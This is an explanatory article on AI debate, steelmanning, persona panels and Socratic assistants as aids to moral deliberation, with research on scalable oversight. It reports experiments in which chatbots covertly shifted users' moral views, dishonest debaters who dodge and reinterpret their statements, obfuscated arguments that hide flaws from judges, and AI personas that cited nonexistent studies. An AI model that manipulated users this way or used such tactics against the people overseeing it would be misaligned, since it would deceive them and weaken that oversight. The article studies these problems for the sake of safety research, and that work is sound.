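# Adversarial AI advocates and debate as aids to moral deliberation

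## What are adversarial designs for moral deliberation, and what are they meant to prevent?

In adversarial designs for moral deliberation, AI systems present competing answers to a moral question to a person who has to decide it. In the best-known design, two systems argue against each other and the person picks a winner. In a milder one, AI writes the strongest case for every serious position, without a debate. Law courts and debating societies work on a similar principle. These designs are meant to prevent AI advice from steering a user's moral views unnoticed, which a system that knows more than the user and argues better could do on purpose or by accident.

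### The trouble with a single adviser

Someone undecided about whether factory farming should be banned might ask an AI for help. Factory farming keeps meat, eggs and milk cheap by raising animals in large numbers and close confinement, mostly indoors. The AI has been trained on far more writing about animal cognition, farm economics and ethics than she will ever read, and it can guess from a few of her messages which considerations move her. It could dwell on the intelligence of pigs and the conditions in slaughterhouses, and mention food prices in passing. Or it could begin with what a ban would cost a low-income family, and treat animal suffering as a matter for better regulation. Every sentence in both answers could be true. But she might well reach a different conclusion depending on which one she read, and she would not notice what the AI left out unless she already knew it.

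Most bad advice is eventually exposed. A driver with bad directions gets lost, and a bad proof fails at some line, but a bad moral argument may never face such a test. An AI can produce bad moral arguments without bad intentions. A developer who wants a good moral adviser might ask philosophers to grade its arguments and train it on the grades. The system would then learn to make arguments that impress philosophers, and those arguments could still be wrong.

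In an early warning, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, imagined software that takes any conclusion, including a moral one, and a description of the audience, then returns the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. People could then no longer join a discussion anywhere, Dai wrote, "without risking their object-level values being hijacked". Object-level values are the things a person cares about, such as the welfare of animals, as distinct from her views on how to settle moral questions. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo quoted Dai's passage in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), a post he labelled speculation. He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly, with defences improving alongside them.

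Chatbots now routinely write confident one-sided cases on request, which is part of what Dai imagined. *Arguing all sides with ChatGPT 4.5*, for example, includes a case that AI poses no substantial danger. Researchers have begun to test directly whether such systems can change people's moral views.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral conversation. The first chatbot argued for leniency when the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 where it argued for leniency and rose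 from 3.2 to 4.4 where it argued for strictness, and neither shift had faded two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that people did not notice the influence. This evidence is indirect, because rating how convincing a chatbot was is different from being asked what it was trying to do.

The design also makes it hard to separate the chatbot's effect from ordinary drift, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people give them a second time, and this chatbot always pushed in that direction. The authors report supplementary analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but the sample is small, and only 26 people contributed to the strictness result.

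A second experiment avoids the problem. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. One reasoned from deontology, the view that morality consists in keeping to certain rules whatever the consequences, and the other from utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest overall well-being. The researchers randomly assigned 124 people to discuss the same 20 moral dilemmas with one version or the other. The two groups started out alike, but afterwards each leaned more towards its own chatbot's framework. On a measure of rule-based inclination, the groups differed by 0.9 standard deviations straight after the conversations and by about 0.5 two weeks later. On the utilitarian measure, the gap fell from almost 1.0 to 0.7. Since everyone discussed the same dilemmas, the direction in which people moved depended on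 which framework the researchers had given the chatbot.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that conversations with AI changed political attitudes by around ten points on a hundred-point scale in a large British experiment. But he doubts that this will matter as much as people fear, because outside a laboratory the hard part is getting someone's attention. He may well be right about political campaigning, but a person who goes to an AI for help with a moral question has already given it her attention.

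### Persuasion and manipulation

It would be convenient if one could simply forbid the adviser to manipulate. That requires saying what manipulation is.

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any change in someone's view brought about by communication, whether through good reasons or other means. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of informing it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes this distinction and contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Simon, however, uses "persuasion" only for changing minds with reasons that people can inspect. The broad sense is practical for researchers because they can measure persuasion as a change in someone's answer without first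 settling whether the change was good.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm to the process of someone's thinking from harmful outcomes. Manipulation always harms the process, because it disregards the person's capacity to deliberate, but it doesn't always lead to a harmful outcome. An adviser that frightened its user into the correct view of factory farming would harm only the process.

Suppose the adviser tells its user, "Imagine spending your life in a crate too narrow to turn around in," which is how some breeding sows spend much of their lives. Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. Philosophers have mostly defined manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) collects counterexamples to each definition. If manipulation means hidden influence, the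 crate sentence doesn't count, because anyone can see its purpose. But nagging wouldn't count either, since everyone notices it, and most people would call it manipulative. If manipulation means any influence that works through something other than reasons, the crate sentence seems to count, but so does every appeal to the Golden Rule, which also involves imagining being on the receiving end. The pressure definition covers a different sort of case, such as an adviser that makes its user ashamed to disagree.

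On the remaining account, manipulation is trickery, meaning that the manipulator gets someone to form a false belief or feel an emotion that does not suit the situation. Whether pity for the sow suits the situation depends on how much her confinement matters morally, which is what the user was trying to find out. Someone who thinks animal suffering matters a great deal will say that the sentence drew attention to a fact people prefer to ignore, while someone who thinks it matters little will say that the sentence exploited the user's sympathy. So telling manipulation from honest persuasion on a moral question can require answering the question itself.

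Even when all the information is accurate, the choice of which facts to present can be manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. It acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

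Even a good list of forbidden tricks might not be enough to prevent manipulation. In experiments with 10,101 participants and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues in the model's messages did not consistently predict how likely the model was to change people's beliefs or behaviour. A developer could therefore remove these cues and leave much of an adviser's influence in place. A large part of the appeal of adversarial designs is that they do not need a definition of manipulation that everyone accepts in advance. They rely on a second system with the ability and the incentive to find whatever is misleading in the first system's case and show it to the person deciding.

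### One question, several designs

In research on these designs, an advocate is an AI system that argues for one position, whether assigned or chosen. The judge is the person or AI model that hears the advocates and gives the verdict. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, commonly over several rounds so that each can attack the other's arguments, and a judge picks the winner. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Consultancy is a harsher test than everyday advice, because experimenters often assign the answer without regard to whether it is right. A steelman is the strongest version of a position, stated so that its holders would accept it. The word is a play on "straw man", a version made to be easy to refute.

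A single adviser asked about factory farming might recommend phasing in a ban over fifteen years, arguing that the suffering is vast and that people mostly get cheaper meat in return. The reader would have a clear answer and the reasons for it, but little idea what else the adviser could have said.

Two advocates would give her an argument to follow. One describes the confinement and the number of animals in it. The other replies that a national ban would push production into countries with weaker rules and raise prices for the people least able to pay them, while tighter welfare law could end the worst practices at lower cost. The ban's opponent then objects that the description came from the worst farms. Its supporter answers that most of the animals are still kept indoors under existing welfare laws, and that the opponent's price forecast was made by assuming shoppers would never switch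 to other foods. The reader then has to judge who won.

A set of steelmanned cases would look more like a short anthology:

- Using animals for food is wrong in itself, so that a ban on factory farms is only a beginning.
- The suffering outweighs the benefits of cheap food, and a ban is justified for that reason.
- The state should outlaw the cruellest practices and let the industry continue.
- The choice belongs to farmers and shoppers.

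A rancher who read the last case in full should recognise it as the best version of his own view. But nobody argues against any of the cases, so a mistake in one stays there unless the reader finds it.

### What the designs are supposed to achieve

Debate is meant to keep tricks from working by giving each advocate an equally capable opponent that will point them out. Our reader cannot tell that the price forecast rests on an odd assumption, but the opposing advocate can, and it benefits from telling her. If this works reliably, an advocate's best strategy is to have the better case.

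In 2020, Kokotajlo considered a version of this hope, that if every side has powerful software for making arguments, perhaps the winning side is more likely to be correct. He thought this possible but not probable, since two decades of widespread internet use did not seem to him to have had that effect. He allowed that people might make it true in some domains "by setting the rules of the debate".

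The worry is that the more persuasive side will win, whether or not it is right. Christian Terwiesch, a business-school professor who has studied AI-generated ethical advice, told Scientific American that someone skilled at persuasion can also persuade him that their ethical advice is good. Adding an opponent does not obviously solve this, because the same skill can make a weak argument look strong and a sound objection look like quibbling, and the person who has to tell the difference is the one who needed help in the first place.

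Whether a design succeeds also depends on what it is for, and people who discuss these designs can have quite different aims in mind.

One aim is to reach a correct verdict. This aim is the easiest to test when experimenters already know the answer, but the hardest to apply to factory farming, where no one has an answer that all sides accept and philosophers dispute whether a correct one exists. Some parts of the question are more tractable because they are matters of fact, such as how a ban would affect the price of eggs, even if nobody knows the answer yet.

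Another aim is a verdict that the person would still endorse later, on reflection. This aim does not presuppose any moral truth independent of what people think. If our reader backs a ban after a stirring debate and decides a month later that she was carried away, the debate has not met it. But persistence alone is too weak a test. Lyu and colleagues found that their effects lasted two weeks and took this as evidence that people had internalised the arguments. That may be right, but people would then have internalised whichever framework the researchers happened to give them. A better test is whether the person still endorses the verdict after hearing a good case for the other side and an honest account of how she reached her view.

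A design might also aim to help the person understand the question better, so that she can give the reasons for and against a ban and explain why she weighs them as she does. She could reach the correct verdict without this understanding. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, point out that it would be odd to believe that eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. In one of their experiments, a chatbot gave advice on moral dilemmas and offered good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons persuaded people no more than none at all, while absurd reasons seemed to put them off. People apparently checked that the advice was not ridiculous and then took it. The result shows how someone can adopt an answer without the reasoning for it, although the research concentrated on everyday conflicts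 between self-interest and helping others, and people may think harder about a national ban.

A design can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. A debate might bring our reader to the right verdict on factory farming because she trusted the advocate that sounded more confident, without her understanding the question any better. After an evening with the steelmanned cases, she might be able to explain all four positions to a friend and still not know how to vote.

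## How does an AI debate work, and why might the better reasons win?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer or check by themselves. Developers often train an AI by having people rate its answers, but a rating does little good if the rater cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, suggested that a second system attack the first system's answer and the first system respond, until the disagreement was small enough for a person to settle.

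### The game and its central claim

The simplest version has two advocates and a human judge:

1. Both advocates receive the same question.
2. Each advocate states an answer.
3. The advocates take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly as much as the loser loses.

The debate is zero-sum, meaning one advocate can gain only at the other's expense, so the two have no reason to cooperate in fooling the judge. The judge follows an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The advocates can be two copies of the same model, which improves by playing against itself, much as the best Go programs do.

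After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. Someone who asked it about factory farming might never see an opposing advocate, and would benefit only if the training debates had made the system honest. Letting her watch a debate is a different use of the method, but the reason to expect the better case to win is the same.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep its story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one place where the story fails. Irving and colleagues don't claim to have proved this, and they treat it as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

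If the claim is true, lying is a losing strategy. Irving and colleagues then hope that both advocates tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither advocate could do better by changing only its own strategy. They also hope that ordinary training methods will get close to such an equilibrium, but this could fail even if the central claim is right. Two advocates might learn to be honest and lose the ability to catch lies because they no longer encounter any, so that one could then win easily by lying again.

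### One line of argument for a whole tree

Irving and colleagues use an imagined example to explain how a short debate could settle a large question. Two advocates, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

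A judge who stopped listening after Bob's first statement would have picked Bali without thinking about the passport. One who stopped after Alice's reply would have picked Alaska without knowing about the faster passport service. The debate should therefore go on until one advocate has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

A complete comparison would also have to cover Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers, the time of year and every other destination. Its arguments would form a tree, with each claim branching into possible replies and each reply into further replies. Nobody could read the whole tree, and the debate follows only one path through it. But if Alice had known a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. So if Bob can answer her best objection, the judge has some reason to think he could have answered the others.

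This inference depends on how skilled the advocates are. If Alice is weak, the judge learns little about Bali from her failure to find a serious objection. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two Go professionals. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

The rules also discourage debaters from changing their answers. If Alice responded to the suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she should lose, because Bali was enough to defeat her original answer. That makes sense in training, where the aim is to have the best answer ready at the start. But in a conversation about factory farming, an adviser that abandoned its first proposal for a better one would be helping the user.

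### The PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues back up the intuition with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Some problems are quick to solve. Others, like a very large sudoku, may be slow to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished solution. A person who rates an AI's answers one at a time is limited to what she can check. According to the theorem, a judge who can make only quick checks can nevertheless get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" means that the memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.)

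Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion, and the judge has no time to count them. Alice also has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about thirty splits a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice's first answer was correct, Bob has no way to win.

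*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of a debate's transcript the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. Its results suggest that this number can stay small even when the task is complex.

However, the theorem assumes that the judge is right about every small claim that the debate ends on, and that both advocates play perfectly with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Even if an honest strategy would always win, a training process might not find it. For reasons like this, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervising AI should centre on learning.

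### A test with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a standard image set of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to guess a digit from a few scattered pixels. The two advocates saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose pixels that would mislead the judge.

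When the judge saw six pixels picked at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When the advocates picked the six pixels, and the dishonest advocate had to name its digit before any pixel was shown, the honest advocate won for 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

Committing to an answer in advance accounted for much of this. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, the honest advocate won only 74.4% of the games with six pixels and 59.7% of those with four. A liar who hasn't committed can try to make a 4 look like a 9, then switch to a 7 if the pixels suit it better. Commitment also left the judge with only two digits to compare, but Irving and colleagues helped offset this advantage by playing a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counting the image as a loss if even one worked.

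Most of the lies that still succeeded were of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. The rules allowed advocates to reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit. This limit on evidence helped the liar, because an honest advocate could not disprove the 8 by revealing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

The experiment supports the idea that honest selection of evidence can beat dishonest selection. It is much weaker evidence about debates in ordinary language, where advocates can state falsehoods and appeal to emotion. The advocates in the experiment were search programs that made no verbal arguments and could test their moves on the judge beforehand.

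### How it differs from a courtroom

A defence lawyer argues for the defendant whatever the facts are, and the MNIST experiment similarly assigned one advocate to lie. In the game as Irving and colleagues designed it, each advocate chooses its own answer, so neither has to lie and both may choose the same one. The researchers let advocates choose because they do not want to train systems to deceive people, and because nobody can assign the false answer before knowing which answer is false.

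So two advocates might both support a ban on factory farming and compete only to give the most useful true explanation. Their agreement would be reassuring if each had looked hard for a reason to disagree. But if they are copies of one model, they may share a blind spot, and the user couldn't tell.

The AI game also differs from competitive debating in how it is won. Competitive debaters lose credit if they leave any of their opponent's arguments unanswered, but an AI advocate can win by exposing a flaw in just one argument and ignoring the rest. Without this rule, the advocates would have to deal with every branch of the tree instead of following one path.

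Judges may find the rule unnatural. If Bob makes a moving point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still side with Bob because of the moving one. Sometimes the judge would be right, because many sound conclusions rest on several pieces of evidence, none of which is decisive. One outdated statistic about pig farms, for example, does not defeat the case for banning factory farms. Irving and colleagues suggest that advocates in such debates state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the advocate overstated it. They add that this needs testing, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

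### When the judge runs out of patience

The PSPACE theorem assumes that the debate can run for as many turns as the problem requires. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies shorter debates. In its simplest model, called feature debate, a list of basic facts, or features, describes the world completely. Each argument truthfully reveals one feature. The judge knows beforehand how likely each feature is and updates correctly on what the advocates reveal, but hears only a fixed number of arguments. The advocate whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

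Suppose the question is whether a ban on factory farming would reduce animal suffering overall. It would if and only if several conditions all held, such as inspectors enforcing the ban and imports not replacing the banned meat. In this example they all hold, so the true answer is yes. The judge initially thinks each condition is as likely to hold as not, independently of the others, and each advocate may reveal two facts.

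With two conditions, the judge initially gives "yes" a probability of one in four. When the honest advocate reveals that both conditions hold, the probability rises to one and the advocate wins.

If there are four conditions, the judge starts by putting the probability of "yes" at one in sixteen. The honest advocate can reveal only two of the conditions, while the opponent uses its turns on irrelevant facts. The judge ends at one in four, so the false answer, "no", wins even though neither advocate has said anything untrue.

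A more suspicious judge might do better. Kovařík and Carey's judge ignores that advocates choose their evidence, and so draws no conclusion when the opponent of the ban doesn't mention a condition that failed. In their model, honesty is safe as long as the answer depends on no more features than each advocate has turns to reveal. If it depends on even one more, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

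The model also includes a form of stalling. An advocate can raise a problem in one turn that takes the opponent several turns to explain away, and the judge may run out of patience first. Kovařík and Carey recommend checking whether the result changes when the advocates speak in the opposite order. If it changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

Debates work better when each argument counts independently for or against an answer, as in a list of pros and cons. Each advocate then does best by presenting its strongest arguments, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The verdict can still be wrong if one side has much more left to say when time runs out. In a short debate, two strong arguments for a ban could defeat twenty modest arguments against it, even if the twenty together should outweigh the two.

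### Flaws that nobody can find

More time doesn't help an honest advocate who doesn't know what to say. In late 2019, OpenAI researchers had people play the advocates in debates about physics puzzles. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that dishonest debaters dodged questions and reinterpreted their own earlier statements when it helped them. For AI advocates, they proposed a form of cross-examination. The debate system would save a copy of an advocate each time it made a statement, and the opponent could later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy would have no record of the debate after that point, so it could not tailor its answer to what had happened since.

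That rule does not address the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in 2020. An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate in practice. Their simplest example concerns a very large number that mathematicians know to have prime factors, although nobody has found them. A dishonest advocate claims that it has no prime factors because there are none below a chosen value and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest advocate cannot reliably say which without being able to find the factors, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

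Here the honest advocate might persuade the judge that something was wrong, since looking for factors is obviously a hard way to settle the question. Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could build less conspicuous versions for every physics question they were studying. The debater starts with the answer it has to defend and picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it. It then defends each of these two points in the same way, and so on. In a version they work out in formal logic, each round doubles the number of claims, but exactly one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and an opponent who can only check them at random will almost certainly miss the false one.

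The same could happen in the factory farming debate if one advocate produced a long economic model that forecast ruinous food prices. The other advocate might have good reason to reject the forecast, because prices barely moved in comparable cases, but be unable to find the faulty assumption. It could say only that the model must contain a mistake. A dishonest advocate could say the same about a sound model, and the judge would have no good way to tell the two debates apart.

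Barnes and Christiano concluded that the PSPACE theorem had raised too much hope for debates between advocates with limited computing power. A judge can trust an argument if it is short enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument. Long experience often teaches experts things they cannot break down into steps a layperson could check.

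### The prover-estimator protocol

One way around the problem is to make an advocate write out its whole argument in a form that people can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives such a protocol, in which the honest side needs little more computation than solving the task would take, and the judge still checks only a fixed number of steps. But this gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that advocates need to spell out only the part they disagree about.

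*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps that advantage by giving the two advocates different jobs. The prover breaks its case into smaller claims. The estimator only gives the probability that each claim is true, and does not have to find the flaw. The prover then chooses a claim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. In each round, the prover gains if it correctly identifies an error or inconsistency in the estimates, and loses if it picks the wrong direction. At the end, the human judge rules on a claim small enough to check.

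Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither advocate knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% probability of being true while holding that they are not all true. If the prover picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, it will be right nine times out of ten. But it gains only 0.1 when it is right, the difference between 90% and certainty, and loses 0.9 when it is wrong. On average it gains nothing, because the obfuscation that hid the flaw from the estimator also hides it from the prover.

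An honest prover can catch an estimator that gives unreasonable probabilities, because it can trace the error through successive rounds until the estimator contradicts itself or the judge corrects it. The stakes rise each round, so an estimator caught late loses more than it gained earlier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, telling the truth is the prover's best strategy.

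The most important assumption is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the individual claims must not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, reversing one result in ten would still leave a majority in its favour. A chain of a hundred claims that must all be true is much less stable. If an estimator gives each claim a probability of 99% and the doubts are independent, the whole chain has a probability of only 37%.

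The prover must also have the correct answer to every smaller claim it might have to defend, and the estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average result over many questions, so single debates can still go wrong. A July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since presented a simpler protocol that handles the same class of problems.

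An honest estimator can defeat false arguments even when they are unstable, but the protocol also rejects true conclusions that the prover can support only with unstable arguments. This is a real drawback for moral questions. A case for banning factory farming might be stable if it draws on many separate considerations and would survive the loss of a few, but it would not be if it depends on every one of a long series of premises about what pigs feel, how much their pain matters, what shoppers would do and so on.

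### A judge who is wrong about the small claims

All of these protocols rely on the judge to get the last, smallest claim right. Irving and colleagues worried that people might simply believe what they want to hear. Psychologists have found that people tend to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion (belief bias). If a debate about factory farming comes down to a premise that both advocates accept and the judge does not, the rules provide no further way to settle the disagreement. Even a correct verdict might not be enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an advocate restricted to accurate statements can still use framing to influence how the judge interprets the evidence.

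Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could accept that debate works for telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs and still doubt that it would work for complex moral questions. They asked whether people could be argued out of wrong moral sentiments. They suggested testing whether adding debate reduces bias on a subject where people tend to give biased answers when they decide alone.

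## How else can AI systems present every side of a moral question?

In a debate, an advocate gains only by beating its opponent. Other designs show people several sides of a question without declaring a winner. An AI might write a separate essay for each position, act out a committee meeting, play several philosophers in conversation, or help a group draft a statement that everyone can accept.

### A steelman for each position

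In the simplest design, one AI writes the strongest case for every side. Since no opponent attacks these cases, the design needs another way to check that they are fair. The obvious check is to show each case to people who hold that view and ask whether it states their view fairly.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter check in 2011, the ideological Turing test. It adapts the original Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. In Caplan's version, a person tries to pass for a believer in a view she rejects. To apply it to an AI, a developer could collect essays by ranchers who oppose a ban, mix in some that the AI wrote, and ask other ranchers to pick out the imitations. If the ranchers do no better than chance, the AI can at least sound like them.

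An early project came close to this by training a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *AI Moral Enhancement* (Volkman and Gabriels, 2023) reports that experts on Dennett often mistook the model's text for his own.

But an AI can sound like a believer without making the best case for the belief. Many ranchers presumably argue no better than anyone else, so an AI that imitated an average rancher would pass the test while leaving out the best arguments for ranching. A philosopher, on the other hand, might defend ranching with a theory of property rights so abstract that no rancher would recognise it. A steelman has to be both strong and acceptable to the people it speaks for, so a developer would also have to ask the ranchers whether they had ever read a better case for their view.

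The ranchers' approval would make a poor reward in training. An AI trained only to please them might leave out facts they find awkward, and a case that satisfies everyone who holds a view can still contain false claims.

Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, describe a related prototype called CONSIDER, which presents only the view the user disagrees with, in a one-to-one exchange. They designed it for subjects such as abortion and immigration, where people's opinions often mark which group they belong to and disagreement can feel like a personal threat. They do not count a move towards the middle as a success. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 on a scale of views about immigration may have reconsidered, but she may also be tired of the conversation or have deferred to a machine that sounded authoritative.

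CONSIDER is meant to help users understand their own values better. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues take this aim from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which gives three reasons to take opposing views seriously. The opposing view may be right. If it is wrong, it may still contain part of the truth. Even if it is completely wrong, answering it teaches people why they believe what they do. None of these benefits requires the two sides to agree.

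Unlike a full set of cases, CONSIDER risks swaying its users in one direction, although knowing that it is there to disagree with them may put them on their guard. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues tested also argued against each person's starting view, and it had lasting effects.

### Panels of AI personas

In a panel, speakers with different positions can respond to each other without one being declared the winner. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) introduced ADEPT, a system in which AI personas act out an ethics committee. Each persona follows a text file that lists its moral commitments, the questions it likes to ask and its reading. The personas make opening statements, rebut one another and vote by secret ballot. They aren't rewarded for being on the winning side, since their only instruction is to represent their outlook. The user receives the vote and a full record of how the panel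 reached it.

Zohny tested ADEPT on a hospital with more Covid patients than ventilators. The personas chose among four policies:

- **Reassess:** Give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, check every 48 hours, and move a ventilator to someone else if a patient's outlook becomes much worse.
- **Lottery:** Rank patients by their chances, and break ties with a lottery that slightly favours health workers and people from deprived areas.
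- **No withdrawal:** Allocate each ventilator once, by the patients' chances, and leave it in place unless treatment becomes futile.
- **Essential workers:** Reassess as in the first policy, but give essential workers extra points.

There were two panels of six. Four personas sat on both, and Zohny changed the other two. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, his own account of the experiment, gives the votes:

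| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Reassess | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassess | Lottery |
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | (absent) |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | (absent) |
| Kantian deontologist | (absent) | No withdrawal |
| Legal specialist | (absent) | Lottery |

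The lottery won by four votes to two both times, so a hospital that saw only the verdicts would not know that three of the four personas that sat on both panels had changed their votes, or why. The nurse switched after the legal specialist argued that taking a ventilator from a patient could break British law and violate the right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The consequentialist switched after counting lawsuits, staff distress and lost public trust as harms. The virtue ethicist joined the Kantian in holding that nobody should disconnect one patient for another's benefit.

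However, Zohny ran each panel only once, with o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, playing every persona. Language models give different answers on different runs, so the same panel might have voted differently a second time. The records show which arguments came before a change of vote, but two runs cannot establish that changing the members caused that change. Running each panel fifty times would be a better test.

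The personas also sometimes cited studies that do not exist, as the Uehiro Oxford Institute acknowledges in its account. At least one vote in the second panel depended on a point of law, which a hospital would want a lawyer to check before relying on the result.

Whoever picks the personas strongly influences what the user hears. A panel on factory farming with an animal-rights theorist, a Buddhist, a climate scientist and one pig farmer would look diverse but would probably lean towards a ban. Zohny suggests tools that point out missing voices, and some form of peer review to check that each persona represents its viewpoint properly.

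Even a persona's personal details can affect a debate. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues staged debates between AI systems on 131 moral dilemmas about relationships, and gave the debaters different ages, genders, countries, social classes, ideologies and personalities. These traits affected both the debaters' initial positions and the debates' outcomes. So a developer who writes the pig farmer as a gruff man of seventy and the animal-rights theorist as a friendly young professor may change the outcome without changing either side's arguments.

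### Several mentors or one Socrates

Volkman and Gabriels want the user to join the conversation. They propose a collection of AI mentors, each trained in a particular tradition of thought. One might be a virtual Epictetus, after the Stoic philosopher, and another a virtual Confucius. The mentors would argue with the user and perhaps with each other, and the user would draw her own conclusions.

This was partly a response to a proposal for a single Socratic assistant, which the philosopher Francisco Lara made with Jan Deckers in 2020 and developed in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021). The assistant would take no side and would not tell users what to conclude. If a user said that a ban on factory farming would be wrong because it would make food less affordable, the assistant might ask what evidence she had about prices, what she meant by "affordable", and whether she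 would accept any cruelty that made food cheaper. It could also describe what philosophers have said about the question and warn her if she was too tired to think well.

Volkman and Gabriels object that the real Socrates had a point of view and was "not a neutral librarian". They also argue that a single assistant won't do much for someone with bad values if it only helps her reason consistently from them. If it instead nudges her towards better values, its designers must already know which values are better, and a user who disagrees can only obey or ignore it. With several mentors, each can argue hard for its own view because the user can turn to another. Volkman and Gabriels compare this to science, where researchers favour their own theories and rely on colleagues to expose their biases.

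They would measure success by how clear, convincing, deep and sensitive the user's own contributions become, as a teacher measures a philosophy student's progress. They say it is an empirical question whether AI mentors can produce this improvement.

Volkman and Gabriels accept the objection that philosophical mentors who disagree make moral questions harder, but reply that this is the proper job of philosophy. That is a good answer for someone with years to spend on ethics, but it is less useful to someone who has to vote on a ban next week. She might also consult only the mentor who agrees with her.

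The Socratic assistant works directly on the user's own reasoning, so she has less to read and fewer arguments to resist. But questions can also steer people, even when the assistant makes no claims. For example, it would be taking a side if it often asked about the pigs and rarely about food prices.

### Mediation that looks for common ground

AI mediation serves a group whose members disagree, while the designs described so far serve one person at a time. Its best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public deliberation.

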